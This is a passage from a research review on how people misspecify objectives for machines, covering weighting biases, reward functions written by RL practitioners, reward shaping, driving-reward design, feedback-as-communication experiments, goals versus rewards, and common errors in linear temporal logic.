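In the experiment, the researchers decided how finely to divide each objective, so the amount of detail did not reflect what the participants valued. Designers make this decision themselves, and one might write three separate safety criteria because safety matters to them or because unsafe behaviour is easy to break down into items that a grader can check. A reward-inference method that treated all the extra weight as an error would sometimes remove a real preference.

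### The pull towards equal weights

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that the splitting effect is a form of anchoring. People start by dividing the weight equally among the items in front of them, then adjust towards what they really want, but not far enough. In its simplest form, for a list of $n$ criteria, the written weight is

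$$\hat{w}_i = (1 - a)\,\frac{1}{n} + a\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the intended weight and $a$ is how far the person adjusts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

Suppose a designer wants speed to count for 0.6 and safety for 0.4, but starts from equal weights and adjusts only halfway. With two criteria, they write 0.55 for speed and 0.45 for safety. If they divide safety into three criteria, for the vase, the floor and people, each of the four criteria starts at 0.25. Speed then ends up at 0.425 and the three safety criteria total 0.575, so safety counts for more than speed, contrary to what the designer wanted.

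The judgments about causes of death were similarly too even. Slovic and colleagues report that people generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones.

However, average weights can be nearly equal even when no individual's weights are. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, use data from earlier experiments to show that averaging across a large group pulls weights towards equality, and that such averages don't describe individuals. If three designers each put 0.8 on a different criterion and 0.1 on each of the other two, their average is one third for every criterion, and a designer model fitted to that average would misstate all three designers' weights.

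*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. The proposed explanation is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another. Rescaling the answers to add up to 1 then creates further distortions. For example, someone who gives speed 10 points and safety 5 has given safety a third of the total. If they split safety into three criteria and still give each one 5 points because it seems about half as important as speed, safety gets 15 of 25 points, or 60%.

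A reward-inference method would probably work better if it used the order of the written weights and ignored their exact sizes. The order isn't completely reliable, though, because changing the structure of the tree sometimes changed it too.

People may also misjudge how much weight they give each factor. To test this, researchers ask someone to judge many cases, use regression to estimate how much each factor influenced the judgments, and compare these estimates with the weights the person says they used. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed early studies of this kind in 1971 and concluded that people overestimate how much they rely on minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. The stated weights were therefore more even than the estimated ones, as Jacobi and Hobbs's model would predict.

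When a person's stated weights differ from the weights implied by their ratings, either set could be closer to the intended objective. If a manager says that punctuality and kindness matter equally but rates employees almost entirely on punctuality, the stated weights may not reflect what the manager wants. Or the manager may sincerely value kindness but neglect it when making quick judgments. A method that learns only from a designer's ratings would treat that neglect as a preference.

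### Weights depend on ranges

If a buyer gives quality a weight of 0.6 and price a weight of 0.4, those numbers have no definite meaning until we know how much quality and price can vary. In decision analysis, each attribute usually gets a score from 0 for the worst available level to 1 for the best. The weight is then the value of going from worst to best. If the range shrinks, that improvement is worth less, so the weight has to shrink too.

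If value rises in a straight line with each attribute, the correct new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i \, R_i' / R_i}{\sum_j w_j \, R_j' / R_j}$$

where $R_i$ is the old range of attribute $i$ and $R_i'$ is the new one. The division at the end makes the weights add up to 1 again.

Suppose the buyer chose these weights when prices ran from 10 to 100, a range of 90. The weights then imply that the buyer would pay up to (0.6 / 0.4) × 90 = 135 more for the best quality than for the worst. If the buyer moves to a market where quality varies as much as before but prices run only from 40 to 50, the price weight should fall to 0.4 × 10/90 = 0.044. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, the price weight is about 0.07 and the quality weight about 0.93.

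If the buyer leaves the price weight at 0.4, the formula values the same improvement in quality at only (0.6 / 0.4) × 10 = 15. Take a poor product that costs 40 and a good one that costs 50, with quality scores of 0.3 and 0.9:

| Price weight | Score of the poor product | Score of the good product | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (unchanged) | 0.58 | 0.54 | Poor |
| 0.07 (corrected) | 0.35 | 0.84 | Good |

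The difference in quality is worth 81 by the buyer's own standards, but a system that maximised the unchanged formula would give it up to save 10.

People tend to adjust their weights too little when attribute ranges change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and compared the changes in people's weights with those the theory requires. On an index where 1 means full adjustment, their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34. The error was smaller when they derived the weights by regression than when they asked people directly for the ratio between two weights.

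Even partial adjustment would help the buyer in the example. Moving the price weight a third of the way from 0.4 to 0.07 gives about 0.29, which is enough to make the good product win. But quality would still count for less than a fifth of what the buyer intended, so the formula would get closer choices wrong.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights in two experiments. When participants directly stated how important each attribute was, their weights did not change with the range of values the attribute could take. This is worrying because designers do much the same when they assign a weight to each criterion in a rubric.

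The apparent error may be just a misunderstanding about which range people mean, though one finding makes this less likely. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight the attributes of apartments and of possible sites for natural gas plants. They interpreted the results as suggesting that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights because of a fairly artificial change in the list of options. For example, someone who says that rent matters a great deal may reasonably mean rent as it usually varies in their city, not just among the apartments listed. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's own intuitive ranges were no better than weights based on other ranges.

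A designer faces the same problem when a feature of a weighted-sum reward varies more in deployment than in testing. Suppose the coffee robot's reward has penalties for delay and for spilt coffee. In testing, the fastest and slowest runs differ by 20 seconds, and the robot never spills more than 2 millilitres. The designer gives delay a weight of 0.8 and spills a weight of 0.2. Dividing each weight by its range gives a penalty of 0.04 per second of delay and 0.1 per millilitre spilt. Avoiding a millilitre of spillage is therefore worth 2.5 seconds of delay, as the designer wants. The customer's home has a step in the hall, and the robot can spill 50 millilitres if it hurries over it.

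The result then depends on how the code scales the features. If it rescales each one to the range found in the home, the worst possible spill still carries a penalty of only 0.2, the same as five seconds of delay. The robot will therefore spill 50 millilitres to save six seconds, although the designer would have waited 125 seconds to prevent the spill. To match the designer's preference, the weight on spills should have risen to 0.86.

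If the code instead keeps the original penalties per second and per millilitre, the wider range does no harm, provided that the designer's 0.2 referred to spills of up to 2 millilitres. But perhaps the designer was thinking of ordinary kitchen spills of up to 50 millilitres, as Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's interpretation would suggest. In that case they meant a penalty of 0.004 per millilitre, and the reward penalizes spills 25 times too heavily, so the robot will move very slowly to avoid spilling a few drops.

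Test runs would do little to reveal either mistake. When a run can spill at most 2 millilitres, avoiding a spill is never worth more than five seconds of delay. Doubling the penalty for spills would raise that limit to ten seconds, but the robot would still make the same choice between any two runs whose durations differed by more than that. This is one way a reward function can work in an easy layout and fail in a harder one. To interpret a written weight, a reward-inference method must account for how the code scales the feature and for the range the designer had in mind, which the reward function doesn't record.

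## What mistakes do trained practitioners make when they write reward functions?

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small simulated task. Unlike the people who weighed apartments or guessed at causes of death, these participants were writing objectives for a machine. In the hardest version of the task, 16 of the 30 submitted rewards favoured the wrong behaviour.

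### The Hungry Thirsty task

An agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating at the food ends hunger for one step, but only if the agent isn't thirsty. Thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step, and only drinking at the water ends it. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty again and walks back to the water.

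The reward function is just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the reward that states the goal directly, along with the rewards that two participants, P23 and P25, submitted:

| State | The goal itself | P23 | P25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
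| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The participants were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and a postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. Each had an hour to read a description of the task, choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor, and train at least three agents. They talked aloud as they worked. After each run they could watch the agent and see graphs of how much it had eaten and how much reward it had earned. They then submitted their best combination, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four one.

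Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward function and discount factor, so that they would not blame the reward function when an agent had simply failed to learn. They computed another policy for the goal itself, ran both for 100 episodes, and called the reward function valid if the two agents ate equally often.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners, including only 4 of the 12 written for the larger grid. So at least 11 participants wrote a reward that worked in an easy layout but failed in the hardest one, even though the instructions stated that the locations were random.

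### Why a sensible ranking can produce an agent that never eats

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was. P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which seemed best, and −1 to being both, which seemed worst, and considered being free of thirst better than being free of hunger. But a learning system adds up rewards over time, so the best policy for P25's reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Only about 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up.

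P23's reward shows how the adding up goes wrong. We can compare the average reward per step of two policies, ignoring discounting and the 200-step limit. An agent that stays at the water is hungry all the time and thirsty about a tenth of the time, so it earns

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-0.05) = 0.445$$

The other policy walks $d$ steps to the food, eats until thirsty and walks back. To keep the sum short, suppose that the agent carries on to the food even if it gets thirsty on the way, and ignore the moment when thirst strikes during a meal and the time it takes to drink. The agent is still free of thirst after $k$ steps with probability $0.9^k$, so on the way out it spends $n = 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots + 0.9^d$ steps without thirst, on average. If it arrives without thirst, it eats for nine steps on average, which makes $m = 9 \times 0.9^d$ eating steps per trip. The average reward is

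$$\frac{0.5\,n - 0.05\,(d - n) + 1.0\,m - 0.05\,d}{2d + m}$$

| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without thirst on the way out | 2.44 | 5.51 |
| Eating steps | 6.56 | 3.49 |
| Length of round trip | 12.56 | 21.49 |
| Reward for round trip | 7.60 | 5.62 |
| **Average per step, travelling** | **0.61** | **0.26** |
| **Average per step, staying** | **0.45** | **0.45** |

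The shortest distance between food and water on the small grid is three steps, and the longest is nine. The agent does better by travelling between them when they are three steps apart, but at nine steps it does better by staying at the water and never eating. Even an agent that travels but turns back as soon as it gets thirsty averages less than 0.4. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern by exact computation. P23's reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners, but when they are in opposite corners, the best policy keeps the agent hungry and not thirsty.

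P23 ranked the states correctly. The reward [−0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 1.0] ranks them the same way, but the same arithmetic now gives the agent 0.16 per step for travelling nine steps and 0.09 for staying. The ranking doesn't specify how many steps in a mediocre state are worth one step in a good state, and the number that produces the right behaviour depends on the distance to the food.

Some effective rewards don't rank the states sensibly. For a version of the task without a time limit, Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009 that the best-performing reward function was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It gives twice as much reward for being fed but thirsty as for being neither hungry nor thirsty, though nobody would rate the first state as more pleasant.

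Knowing that rewards accumulate doesn't always help. P23 explained during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect rewards at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state.

Booth and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that rewards were invalid mainly because participants neglected how reward accumulates. The worked examples make this plausible, but ranking states doesn't always lead to an invalid reward. If 25 participants ranked states and 14 wrote rewards that were valid in the hardest layout, at least nine did both.

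For reward inference, this suggests treating a written reward partly as a ranking of states. That would recover P23's wish for an agent that is neither hungry nor thirsty, but it would not fully correct P25's reward. P25 ranked being free of thirst above being free of hunger, although drinking matters in this task only because it lets the agent eat.

### Rewards that fit one layout or one algorithm

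The program placed food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent. The two are in opposite corners in 4 of the 12 possible layouts, so a reward function used to train only one agent had a two-in-three chance of never being tested on such a layout. Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions in under an hour, so they can't have tested many of them thoroughly. They were in much the same position as Schauer's judges, who write a general rule with one case in view.

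A reward function can also work well with one learning algorithm and fail with another, which Booth and colleagues call *overfitting*. They first tested for this without participants, by training agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranking the functions by how much the agents ate during training. Then they changed the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience changes the agent's estimates, and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

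They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that participants had written, all of them valid in easy layouts. Correlations between the algorithms' rankings of these functions ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], agents trained by one algorithm were fed for an average of 232,055 steps over 5,000 episodes, while agents trained by another were fed for an average of 107 steps.

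Noise probably explains part of these low correlations, because each score averages only ten training runs. But when the researchers repeated the most extreme comparisons many more times, the differences remained. Changing the discount factor also reshuffled the rankings (correlations of 0.04 to 0.12). This is weaker evidence of overfitting, because the discount factor is part of the objective.

To test whether participants had overfitted, Booth and colleagues selected the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier attempt beat the submitted reward by at least four fed steps per episode with at least one algorithm. With one algorithm, for example, a reward that P20 abandoned gave about 28 fed steps per episode, while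 its replacement gave 0.2.

The 68% comes from a generous test, which counted an earlier reward as better if it beat the submitted one with any of three algorithms. When the researchers averaged performance across the three, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had discarded a clearly better reward. Neither test used the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. The results therefore show that people often discarded rewards that would have worked better in other set-ups, but not that the submitted reward was the best one for the participant's own set-up.

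If designers do tune rewards to a particular learner, some of the numbers they write are weak evidence of what they want. For example, a designer might choose a small penalty only because a larger one stopped the agent from learning.

### Shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that guide learning, such as points for each step a robot takes towards the kitchen. Every available algorithm could learn the Hungry Thirsty task from the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of participants shaped their rewards.

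In a lecture on reward design, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes an agent that should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. The designer gives it +1 for every move towards the goal and nothing for other moves. The agent can then step back and forth indefinitely and collect +1 every second step, so it gets more reward by never reaching the goal.

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds the change in potential to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

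$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. A step towards the goal then earns an extra +1 and a step away costs 1, so stepping back and forth earns nothing. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, write out the general argument for tasks that never end. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to

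$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting state. All runs from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In a task that ends, the potential of the final state has to be zero, or the total would also depend on where the run ended.

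Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping is safe in every task. For example, without discounting, if the extra rewards are not changes in potential, two routes between the same two states can earn different extra totals. The extra reward can then make a slightly worse route score higher than the better one. Other kinds of shaping can still be harmless in a particular task. All but one participant in the Hungry Thirsty study used shaping, including at least 13 of the 14 whose rewards were valid in the hardest layout.

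The study's four-number form could not express this kind of safe shaping. A potential based on not being thirsty would reward the agent once when it drank and take that reward back when thirst returned. The form could only reward a state at every step the agent spent in it, which is why P23's agent stayed at the water.

*Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018) compared ways for expert and non-expert designers to speed up learning, and found that shaping was effective and came naturally to them. This helps explain why people use shaping, but the study focused on how fast agents learned, so it doesn't show how often shaping changes the task.

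### Rewards in published driving research

Published reward functions can have problems too, not just those written by students in an hour. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated or real cars, and studied ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly with help from the people who wrote them. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Some rewarded a car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised it for changing lanes, which would also discourage it from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. None of the eight shaped rewards it studied in detail came with an explicit separation between the hints and the goal.

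Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate the returns for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.

In an example from Knox's lecture, a car earns +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes earns 3, while a parked car earns 0. As in the Hungry Thirsty task, each number looks sensible alone, since progress is good and crashing is bad, but the rewards for progress add up to more than the penalty for crashing.

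The other two reward functions passed this test, but still tolerated far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1 - p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the return. One of the two, from a paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Leaving out the small step cost, $p$ is 10/11, so this reward favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once in eleven attempts.

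Knox and colleagues converted each break-even point into kilometres per collision and compared it with US accident figures. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can teach a beginner car never to move. But they point out that the penalty a learner can cope with rises as its driving improves, while the harm done by a crash stays the same. They suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value. If a designer tunes the penalty to a poor driver and never raises it, it reflects the learner's ability more than the designer's wishes.

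All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. So had 22 of the 24 practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues. Of those 24, 18 had judged a reward by watching an agent after training, but only two had scored example runs. Scoring two example runs was enough to reveal the problem with the seven driving rewards, and it would also have revealed the problem with P23's.

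### How far the findings reach

The Hungry Thirsty study used a single grid world, and 29 of its 30 participants were students, some of whom counted as experts because they had passed a course. In the hardest layout, 53% of participants wrote a reward that failed, but with so few people, the true rate among similar designers could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. Working designers would also usually have more than an hour to write a reward.

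The form may have encouraged this error, because it showed people four states and asked for a number for each, which could lead them to rank the states. Someone writing code from scratch might start from events, such as eating, and be less likely to reward an agent for waiting. The driving papers suggest that the problem isn't limited to this form, since the designers chose their own features and still let progress outweigh crashes. But the review covers finished reward functions and doesn't show what their designers were thinking.

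The study also doesn't measure omissions, because it gave participants the goal and every relevant feature. Designers who also have to work out what they want would probably do worse.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues used the same task to test whether practitioners can recognise a good reward function. Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions, which came from the earlier study or were rescaled versions of those. The experiment's main purpose was to test whether an alignment score would help them choose. When they had only the rewards and an expert's ranking of sample runs, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. The researchers deliberately included rewards that rank states by immediate appeal, so 65% is not a typical rate, but it does suggest that practitioners have trouble judging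 such rewards as well as writing them.

A harder task gave similar results. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing between two flags. The five who worked without the alignment score could see the return their weights gave to each of 30 example flights, so they didn't have to calculate it themselves, and they adjusted the weights about 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, which is close to the maximum for five scores with that average, so agents trained on one person's reward must have landed there almost every time and agents trained on the other four almost never.

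## Do people mean by a reward or a formula what the machine takes it to mean?

The practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty study mostly chose numbers to rate how good each state was, but the learning algorithm added the numbers up. People make related mistakes when they reward a virtual dog, list the facts a robot should achieve, or write a logical formula. They usually know what behaviour they want, but they use the notation much as they would talk to another person, and a machine doesn't interpret it that way. These mistakes don't come from forgetting objectives, as happens when people list them on a blank page.

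### Rewards as comments

An owner who gives a dog a biscuit for walking along the garden path might mean to reward the walk, or to tell the dog it is doing the right thing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) turned these possibilities into two models of how a learner responds.

A *reward-maximising* learner treats feedback as something to collect. It chooses the actions with the highest return, as a reinforcement learning system does. An *action-signalling* learner treats feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher has in mind, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

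$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a policy the teacher might want, $h_t$ is the history so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Suppose the learner assumes that teachers praise 90% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones. One "Good dog!" for turning right at a corner multiplies the odds that the teacher wants a right turn there by nine, and a second multiplies them by nine again. Further praise only makes this learner surer of what it already believes, whereas a reward-maximising learner gains as much from the tenth "Good dog!" as from the first.

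To find out which learner people have in mind, Ho and colleagues built a garden of three by three tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left and should reach the house at the top right by going up, up, right and right. The four tiles at the bottom right are flowerbeds. Thirty-nine paid online participants watched 24 dogs make one move each, one for every possible move. They rated each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through "Bad dog", nothing and "Good dog!" to a few treats (+1). Together, the 24 ratings form a reward function, though participants never saw them as one.

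Suppose a participant gives +1 for each correct move and for leaving the flowerbeds, and −1 for each wrong move. A dog that goes straight home earns 4. But just before the house, it can step down into the flowerbeds (−1), left onto the path (+1), up (+1), and right (+1) to where it was. This lap earns 2, and the dog can repeat it.

| Route | Moves | Total feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Straight into the house | 4 | 4 |
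| One lap, then the house | 8 | 6 |
| Two laps, then the house | 12 | 8 |
| Laps for ever | No end | Grows by 2 per lap |

A *positive reward cycle* is a loop, like this one, that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain. Discounting doesn't necessarily remove it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight home is worth 3.44 and circling forever is worth 5.76. A bigger treat at the door would help only if it were worth more than 4.18, and the teacher's slider stops at 1. The teacher would do better to stop rewarding moves along the path, or to make the punishments outweigh those rewards. An action-signalling learner doesn't have this problem, because the same feedback identifies the right move on every tile.

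In Ho and colleagues' experiment, 36 of the 39 participants gave feedback that contained at least one positive cycle, a loop that a dog could repeat for a net gain in reward. For loops through the flowerbeds, Ho and colleagues asked participants which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to nothing. They counted a loop only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would gain from it, so they did not have to assume how many treats make up for a shock. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) first reported the experiment and found only one participant whose ratings followed a reward-maximising pattern.

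Fifteen participants praised right moves and punished wrong ones, much as the action-signalling model predicted. Another 16 praised any step onto a path tile, even one away from the house, so a reward-maximising dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth. Most of the 16 had mentioned reaching the house when they described the task, so they probably hadn't misunderstood it. They seem to have rated places, as the practitioners did when they ranked states. Neither model predicted this pattern. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't design incentives than that they comment on each action.

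The scale mixed spoken feedback with physical feedback, and "Good dog!" might have encouraged participants to treat all the feedback as speech. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Of the 40 who could use only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, 36 still created positive cycles, as did 35 of the 40 who could only praise or scold.

A further experiment tested whether people would change their feedback once they saw a dog going round in circles. Each of 180 people trained one dog for ten rounds, with a bonus that depended on how well the dog later did alone. Some dogs ran reward-maximising algorithms and others ran action-signalling ones. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling dogs reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-maximising dogs kept collecting rewards on the way, and participants did not reduce those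 rewards any more than they did for the action-signalling dogs. The results were similar when the dogs never moved at random, and when the learners on screen were children.

The task was possible, since a simulated teacher that rewarded the dog for entering the house and punished it for walking backwards or entering the flowerbeds could train every algorithm. Human teachers adjust their rewards to some extent. When Ho and colleagues showed people a dog that improved by itself, the participants gradually gave smaller rewards for moves along the path. After seven perfect days they still gave an average of 0.43 per move, although a six-move loop around the garden no longer earned clearly more than zero.

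In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) explain the mismatch by distinguishing reward from *value*, the future reward an action leads to. Honey is rewarding in itself, while opening the jar has value only because it leads to honey. A parent who praises a child for opening the jar has already taken the honey into account. If a machine treats the praise as a reward and adds later rewards to it, it counts the future reward twice, and may earn the most by opening jars repeatedly without eating the honey.

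The participants training the dog reacted to one move at a time, and nobody told them that the learner would add up its rewards. A designer, by contrast, writes the whole reward function in advance and may know how the algorithm works. Still, the trained practitioners made a similar mistake.

### Goals that describe the journey

A goal seems less open to this confusion, because it lists only facts that must be true at the end, with no numbers to add up. Rani and colleagues tested whether people find goals easier to write than rewards. They recruited 15 people online, ten of whom had never taken an AI course. Each watched a robot carry a suitcase, a robot arm stack blocks, and a self-driving car deliver a passenger and charge its battery.

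For each video, participants specified the behaviour once as a goal and once as a reward. They built the goal from a list of six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". For the reward, they filled in a grid with a score for taking each action while each fact was true. The researchers used a planning algorithm to check whether the scores would produce the behaviour in the video. The 15 people produced 45 goals and 45 rewards:

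| Result | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with nothing superfluous | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
| Correct but overspecified | 6 (13%) | 16 (36%) |
| Correct but underspecified | 0 | 4 (9%) |
| Wrong | 37 (82%) | 24 (53%) |

Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was including a fact that was true only midway through the video. In the suitcase video, the robot picks up the suitcase, carries it and puts it down. Some participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" among the facts to achieve. This accurately describes part of the video, but as a goal it requires the robot to be holding the suitcase after putting it down, which is impossible.

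A reward function handles such a fact better, because the robot can collect points for holding the suitcase and then put it down. In the dog's garden, however, rewards for intermediate steps created the loops. Rani and colleagues note that agents in their study could not get stuck in loops, so the 47% may make rewards look better than they are.

Their report of the wrong goals is inconsistent. Their results table labels all the wrong answers as wrong "because gave subset", which would mean that participants had left facts out. In the text, they write that 75% added incorrect facts and "0.027%" left some out. With 37 wrong goals, 0.027% is impossible, but 1/37 is about 0.027, so they probably meant one goal, or 2.7%. The text fits their description of the mistakes, so the label in the table is probably wrong.

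If so, these participants specified too much far more often than too little. This is consistent with the evidence that people forget half of their objectives, because these participants had every relevant fact on the screen.

In one of two follow-ups, Rani and colleagues used videos that highlighted facts as they became false, and five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. This suggests that people can learn quite easily that a goal describes only the final state, although 15 answers from five people are weak evidence.

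In the other, 15 people worked only on the suitcase task and scored facts without actions. They got 67% right in both formats. Rani and colleagues conclude that the actions had helped people write rewards in the main study, but that is hard to reconcile with the results, because people wrote correct rewards more often without actions than with them. The suitcase task may have been easier than the other two.

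In the reverse task, another 15 people saw a goal or a reward function and picked which of three videos it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Choosing among three videos is much easier than writing an objective, so these results don't show that people fully understand the notation. Designers who can correctly explain a finished objective might still write a wrong one.

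Participants strongly preferred goals to rewards. In the main writing study, 87% found goals easier to specify, and participants took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward. Yet they got more than four in five goals wrong, so ease of writing was a poor indicator of accuracy.

### Formulas about time

A designer who wants to describe the journey as well as the end can use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for stating what must hold over time. Engineers use it to check hardware and software, and roboticists use it to specify plans. An LTL formula is true or false of a *trace*, a sequence of moments with a list of the facts that hold at each one. LTL adds four basic operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →):

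| Formula | Name | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| G(upright) | Always | The mug is upright now and at every later moment |
| F(delivered) | Eventually | The coffee is delivered now or at some later moment |
| X(moving) | Next | The robot is moving at the next moment |
| moving U arrived | Until | The robot has arrived at some moment, and is moving at every moment before that |

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand these operators. They collected questions and typical errors from 90 students on a logic course, then tested 57 students from the next year's course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Finally, they asked 11 more students to think aloud as they answered. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

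As in Rani and colleagues' study, people made more mistakes when writing formulas than when reading them. When they translated formulas into English, the 57 students got 23% wrong and the researchers 15%. When they translated English into formulas, the figures were 47% and 28%. The 11 students did about as badly as the 57.

The most common writing error was to leave out G, which means "always". One question asked for a formula meaning that whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later. The correct answer is G(red → F(blue)). Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment, so if the red light is off at the start, it is true whatever happens afterwards. A designer who writes "person nearby → slow" instead of G(person nearby → slow) would likewise allow a robot that starts in an empty kitchen to rush past everyone it meets later. Errors with G of this kind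 appeared in 16% of the 57 students' formulas and 12% of the researchers'.

Another question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on at exactly one moment. Some people wrote F(red and X(G(not red))), where F means "eventually". This formula means that the light is on at some moment and off at every moment after that. It is also true if the light flashes ten times, because the tenth flash satisfies it. A correct version is (not red) U (red and X(G(not red))), which rules out earlier flashes. Twelve of the 57 students and three of the 11 treated F as if it picked out the first red moment, as did researchers in four of their answers.

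In the formula "moving U arrived", U means "until" and requires the robot to arrive eventually, so the formula is false for a robot that keeps moving forever. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought a formula like this would be true in such a case. Only a couple of researchers made this error.

People sometimes read "until" in a formula as meaning that something must then stop. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this error with the sentence "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most English speakers would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but the formula "on U destination" also allows it to keep running. The error appeared in 5% of the translations into English by one group of 57 students and 9% of those by another group of 11, but in only one of the 87 by researchers.

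**People sometimes write "and" when they mean "and then".** They wrote "red and green" when they meant that the green light came on a moment after the red, which should be written "red and X(green)". In English, "she picked up the cup and put it on the table" describes two events in order, but in LTL both sides of "and" apply to the same moment. Mistakes about which moment a part of the formula applies to, including this one, appeared in about 4% of the 57 students' formulas and 5% of the researchers'.

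The names a tool gives its operators can also cause errors. The 57 students used a language in which X is written as "after", and some put it between two conditions, as they would in English, writing "Red after (not Red)". The software silently inserted an "and" and accepted the result, which had a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for the later students and persuaded the makers of a related tool to change how it inserts "and".

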